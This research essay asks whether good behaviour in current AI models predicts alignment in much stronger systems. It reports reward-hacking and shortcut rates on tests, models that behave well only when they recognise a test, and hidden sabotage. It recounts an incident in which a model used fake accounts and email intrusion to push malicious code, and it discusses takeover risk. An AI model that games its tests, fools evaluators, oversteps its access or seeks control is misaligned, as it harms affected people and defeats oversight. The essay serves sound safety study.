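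The table gives Thaman's results for successive models from two companies and for a pair from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The harder versions need about twice as many steps to solve honestly but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Jobs done correctly | Shortcuts, standard version | Shortcuts, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
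| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

OpenAI's models took more shortcuts as they became more capable, while Anthropic's took more at first and then almost none. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of jobs correctly, but their shortcut rates were 0% and 11.8%, respectively, so ability alone doesn't determine the rate.

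Training can change how often a model takes shortcuts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 have the same design, size and pretraining, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took shortcuts 23 times as often as V3. Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder versions. The rise for Opus 4.5 alone could be chance, but a rise in every model probably isn't. When jobs formed a longer chain, the shortcut rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. People will presumably give stronger systems longer jobs with more steps that the agent can't check, so a developer could reduce the rate on any fixed set of jobs and still see it stay level or rise in actual use.

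The choice of test matters even more than these differences suggest. *SpecBench* (2026) reports reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0% of cases on Kernel-Bench, which involves speeding up low-level programs. GPT-5.1-Codex did it less often, at 70.5%, but its hacks inflated the score by more. The gap between the score and the real result also widened as the agents got more steps. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in one study and the highest in another, so it is hard to put a single number on how well it serves its users' goals.

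Newer models still do this. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), nearly every leading coding model in the study tried to hack the reward, although the researchers had made hacking difficult. Some kept trying after identifying the environment as a test. The researchers picked hard tasks, so the results don't show how often ordinary users will encounter this behavior. They also chose not to rank the models, so the paper can't show whether the newest are better than their predecessors.

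Test designers can prevent a lot of it. Thaman cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by hiding files and checking the work more strictly, and the models still did about as many jobs correctly. This helps anyone running agents, but it is better evidence about the environment than about what the models are trying to do.

### Wrong goals or incoherence

A model that fails could be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be doing something different and pointless each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these failures look like. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

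error = bias² + variance

Bias is what the errors have in common, and variance is how much they differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Incoherence rose with the length of the work in every setting the researchers tried, including science questions, bug fixing and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, and their difficulty could explain the rise, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the short ones.

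The effect of size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions and slightly more erratic ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

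Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks like the ones they used. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

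They also say that the scoring of their tasks had no serious flaw, and they worry about what would happen if it did. A flaw in the scoring pushes the model in the same direction every time, and making the model more capable won't correct this. In the invented example below, the flaw adds a constant 0.01 to the error, while each tenfold increase in compute cuts the variance to a tenth.

| Compute | Variance | Error from the flawed score | Incoherence |
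|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 8% |

The first model's errors would look random. In a model a hundred times more powerful, almost all the remaining error would come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Nobody knows how fast variance falls in real systems, but the example shows why a high share of random errors today isn't reassuring by itself.

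The studies of reward hacking used tasks where a model could score well without achieving the goal, and their results look less random. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that reward hacking attempts recurred across problems and that different models used similar sequences of commands. So failures seem to be typically erratic when the scoring is sound and systematic when it isn't. A long real-world project is likely to include both kinds of failure.

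### Separating size from training

Companies change their training methods with every release, so a trend across releases can't isolate the effect of model size. Only some of these studies avoid this problem.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Huang and colleagues, PaLM | size | most of the training | larger models agreed with users more |
| Wei, Kim and colleagues, PaLM | size | most of the training | 6 of 11 tasks got worse, then better |
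| De Marez and colleagues, tuned models | size | model family | larger models gave in less |
| Hägele and colleagues, imitation task | size | task and training method | bias fell faster than variance |
| Yao and colleagues | later training | size and pretraining | tuned models gave in to objections more |
| Thaman, DeepSeek pair | later training | size and pretraining | 0.6% against 13.9% shortcuts |

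The comparison by De Marez and colleagues only approximately isolates the effect of size, because a developer may tune small and large models in the same family differently. Yao and colleagues checked some of their results on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that claims in the prompt had similar effects on large and small models. The TruthfulQA reversal and the rates for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models reflect both model size and everything else the companies changed.

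Stronger models do better at recognizing what people want, but the evidence comes mostly from simple questions with agreed answers. None of these studies tests how well models predict people's moral or social judgments. The closest result is the one on research taste described earlier, where Claude Fable 5 fell well short of human researchers. Skill at recognizing spelling mistakes and trick questions is a poor guide to how well a system would handle a dispute between neighbors.

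Stronger models have also become better at doing what people ask, though this progress has sharply reversed at times. There is no comparable trend in how models behave when they could score higher by doing something else. How often they cheat depends on how the developer trained them, how hard the task is and how easy it is to cheat. Nobody has measured how model size affects this rate with training held fixed.

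In the missing experiment, a developer could train five models, each with about three times the compute of the one before, so that the largest had roughly a hundred times the compute of the smallest. All would get the same mixture of data and the same kind of post-training, including reinforcement learning, with several random seeds at each size. Each model would then take three tests on the same jobs, with a fresh copy for each test. One copy would say whether the user would accept a given shortcut, another would do the job with clear instructions and with incomplete ones, and a third would do it where the shortcut scored higher. Some of the jobs should depend on moral and social judgments, with answers collected beforehand from a broad sample of people.

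The researchers would also have to match the difficulty of the tasks to each model, for example by using tasks that it solves honestly about half the time. Otherwise the largest model would look more honest just because it found the tasks easier. Telling a 2% rate of shortcuts from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 runs per model. Thaman's runs cost $5 to $50 each, so the total would be about $5,500 to $55,000 per model, far less than it costs to train the larger ones.

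If larger models recognized unwanted shortcuts more often than smaller ones but took them just as often, that would be the clearest sign yet that scale improves models' understanding of human goals without making them more likely to adopt those goals. If larger models took fewer shortcuts on equally difficult tasks, some of the improvement now credited to better post-training would be due to scale itself.

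## Whether good behaviour today predicts good behaviour in stronger systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) This is a modest inference from one generation to the next, but Anthropic lists ways it could fail, such as inclinations that change suddenly with scale, or models that recognize tests more often than the company believes. Both worries are much more serious when the inference is about systems a hundred times more powerful.

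### Good behavior from limited ability

A model may have a clean record only because it can't do much harm. Suppose it could succeed at some kind of sabotage in only 1 of every 10,000 jobs, and would attempt it in 5% of those. Its developers would see one act of sabotage in 200,000 jobs, which is easy to miss. If a stronger version could succeed in half of all jobs and was just as inclined to try, it would commit sabotage in 1 of every 40.

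A weak model may be unable to do harm, but its failed attempts can still reveal bad tendencies. A model inclined to sabotage would presumably try sometimes and fail. Its limited ability would hide only the acts that it never thinks of or recognizes as hopeless.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models was low. They agreed mainly because the models couldn't do enough damage, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring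 was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A hundredfold increase in ability would remove the main reason for METR's agreement, so someone who accepts the review's conclusion about July's models can infer almost nothing from it about much stronger ones. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The criticism therefore applies to a written argument, and flaws in that argument may not reflect flaws in the models.

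*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. METR's review (2025) noted that Anthropic meant this assessment to apply to future models too, within a specified scope. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same commentary mentions that Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, so a record can also look clean because nobody was checking.

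### Tests that a model recognizes

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

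In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) adds that it broke into the developer's email. A model without the skill to do this would have had to give up when the developer stood in its way, and its record would have shown less misconduct.

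Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware they were being tested. The results fit both explanations. If training improved the models, the next generation could well be better still. If the models behaved better because they recognized the tests, stronger models will recognize more of them, so their scores will rise while we learn less from them.

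Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and a 90% chance that it always behaves well. The model then passes 50 tests. The table assumes that a model of the first kind fails any test it doesn't recognize, and that recognizing one test doesn't change its chance of recognizing another.

| Share of tests it would recognize | Chance that a bad model passes all 50 | Remaining chance that this model is bad |
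|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 9.6% |

Fifty clean results are almost conclusive in the first row but almost worthless in the last, where a tester would need about 5,300 tests to learn as much. Building a few tests that look like ordinary work would take less effort. Mythos 5's conduct shows that present tests still catch a good deal of bad behaviour, but a tester who sees no failures can't easily tell which row applies.

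### The sharp left turn

Stronger systems could also go wrong without hiding anything. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems would at some point start working very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He called this a "sharp left turn" and expected the systems' alignment not to generalize along with their abilities. In a follow-up, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

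His reason is that the world corrects a system's errors in reasoning but doesn't push its goals toward the ones its designers intended. Arithmetic works the same way in biology as in bridge building, so many different tasks teach a system the same general skills. A bridge designed with bad arithmetic falls down, but a system with the wrong goals can still build excellent bridges.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution, as in the contraception example, but here the timing matters more. Anyone studying our ancestors over millions of years would have seen that hunger and sex drive served reproduction very reliably, although no ape could have reasoned about passing on its genes. Human abilities then grew enormously within about 10,000 years, with little genetic change. People became able to pursue reproduction deliberately, but they mostly went on wanting good food and sex.

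*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in which genes are common remains. Humans began to keep more of what they learned by passing it on through language and culture. AI training never had this problem, because it adjusts the model's parameters directly and keeps the results. Developers also train the behavior they want, whereas evolution could only select genes, and the brain had to learn the rest.

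This is a strong objection to expecting a sudden jump just because humans had one. Some other animals also pass on songs and tool use, though, so culture may not be the whole explanation. Pope is less convincing on goals. Direct training gives developers much better control over what a model does in training, but it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization, as with the system that kept picking up shields.

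*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that we shouldn't stop citing evolution altogether just because we can explain one episode in human history, since that standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. This is fair, but it supports only a weak version of the analogy. Evolution shows that a long record of good results can end when abilities grow. We can't use it to estimate how likely that is, because it happened once and under different conditions.

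*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than ability because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. A child can want a disease cured long before learning any medicine, and the wish doesn't need to change when the child becomes a doctor. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different systems. People can correct a closely supervised model as it works, but a system that works and learns on its own for months builds up knowledge that no developer chose. That is closer to human culture than Pope's comparison suggests. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

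So Pope's argument is strongest for models that learn nearly everything in training. It gets weaker as companies give agents longer tasks and let them learn from their own experience.

### Seven steps instead of one

A reader of Byrnes's review argued that if abilities grow fairly smoothly, developers can learn from each generation and add whatever turns out to be missing from the training data or the written rules, without any dangerously large leap. Byrnes replied that the reader was treating the absence of a sharp left turn so far as a reason to expect none later, though he admitted this paraphrase was uncharitable.

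The arithmetic is sobering even if the reader is right. A hundredfold increase takes a little under seven doublings. If developers are 95% confident that each doubling will go well, and the risks are independent, the chance that all seven go well is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

To be 95% confident about the whole hundredfold, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each step.

The risks probably aren't independent, because successive models share training methods, tests and often the same staff. If we know only that each step, taken alone, has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is between 65% and 95%. It is 65% if no two steps ever fail together, and 95% if a single cause makes them all succeed or fail together. The table shows some cases in between.

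| How the risk is spread | Average chance per step | Chance that all seven go well |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risk at each step | 95% | 70% |
| 90% chance that the method is sound (99% per step), 10% that it is fragile (59% per step) | 95% | 84% |
| Six easy steps at 99%, one hard step at 71% | 95% | 67% |

In the second case, a good record is useful evidence. After three successful doublings, the chance that the method is sound rises from 90% to 98%, and confidence in the fourth step rises with it. In the third case, six easy successes would be no evidence about the hard step. Much of the argument over the sharp left turn is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth. The third is more likely if new abilities arrive suddenly, or if there is a point at which a model first becomes able to avoid correction.

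Correction can raise all these figures. Let c be the share of failures that developers find and really fix before serious harm follows. With independent risks of 5%, the chance of getting through seven steps becomes

(1 − 0.05 (1 − c))⁷

which is 84% for c = 50% and 93% for c = 80%. A fix counts only if it removes the cause. Retraining a model on the test it failed may teach it nothing except how to pass that test, and then c is lower than the developers think. It could also fall as models learn to recognize tests. If developers catch 80% of failures in the first four steps and none in the last three, the result drops from 93% to 82%.

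Outside reviewers also need time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two dates are 113 days apart, which is about how long the time horizon now takes to double, so outsiders were finishing their check of one step in capability around the time the next arrived.

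AI companies don't increase compute one doubling at a time. Anthropic's next large training run may use five times the compute of the last one, or 2.3 doublings at once. The company could test the model at several points during training, but this would help only if it were willing to interrupt an expensive run when a result looks bad.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things as humans do today, and a person would have about as much chance of stopping them as of single-handedly stopping the US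 military.

Christiano doesn't think today's mostly good behavior offers much protection. Training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and he used the Mythos 5 incident to show where that can lead. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, those figures imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would have well over a 30% chance of taking over.

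He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In the terms used above, c is fairly high for the early steps and much lower for the late ones, so successful corrections now are weak evidence that later ones will succeed.

Christiano also doubts that a company could stop if a step went badly. If it paused, someone might steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. He therefore wants AI companies to halt work on better algorithms until they can protect both. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying they should stop "right now". This is a serious gap in the step-by-step argument, which depends on the unstated assumption that whoever finds a problem can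 take the time to solve it.

His percentages are personal judgments, and they depend on how fast AI advances as much as on alignment. Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, could agree with everything Christiano says about training and still worry much less about next year. Developers would have more than a decade to go through the same steps, which would give them time to find out why a correction worked before they had to rely on it.

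### Evidence that should carry over

A shelf that has held one kilogram for years might not hold a hundred. Someone who knows the strength of the wood and brackets can work out whether it will, even without that record. Most of the evidence developers can offer about their models is a record like the shelf's, such as good behaviour on tests, and it might not predict how a much stronger system will behave.

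Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, draws on an approach that starts with good behavior in situations where misbehavior would do limited harm. Developers can test a model only in such situations, but they also need it to behave well when it has a real chance to escape their control. They therefore need evidence that the model isn't faking its good behavior, and an understanding of how behavior generalizes from safe situations to dangerous ones.

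Carlsmith is more hopeful than Soares about meeting this standard. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith aims for enough control over AI systems' motivations and options that people can use the systems' labor safely. A system with rather alien motives could meet that standard if those motives don't lead it to seize control in the situations it actually faces. This considerably shortens the inference from present systems, because present methods might have to hold for only two or three more doublings before AI systems could help find better ones. Christiano hopes for something similar, though people would then have to judge whether the help was honest.

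Anthropic's risk report includes some evidence about causes, from experiments with training designed to go wrong, alongside the record of its earlier models. Anthropic concludes from the record that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely", but from the experiments only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Giving the record more weight may be sensible for the next model. For a model a hundred times more powerful, the experiments deserve more weight, because they show which kinds of training produce bad goals and whether anyone notices. Researchers would need to repeat them on larger models, since a mechanism found in a small model may not be the one that matters in a large one.

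A developer's explanation of bad behaviour can also be self-serving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can quickly fix a misconfiguration, but the training that produced a bad goal may produce it again in the next model.

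Researchers could test whether Mythos 5's successors behave better because of better training or because they recognise tests. They could look for the internal activity that accompanies a model's recognition of a test, suppress it, and rerun AISI's exercise on a sealed network. The newer models should still stay within bounds if training explains the improvement, but behave more like Mythos 5 if test recognition does. Anthropic and AISI could write down their predictions beforehand and repeat the experiment after each doubling in power. Several correct predictions in a row would be a better reason to trust the next model than thousands of passed tests that nobody could explain.
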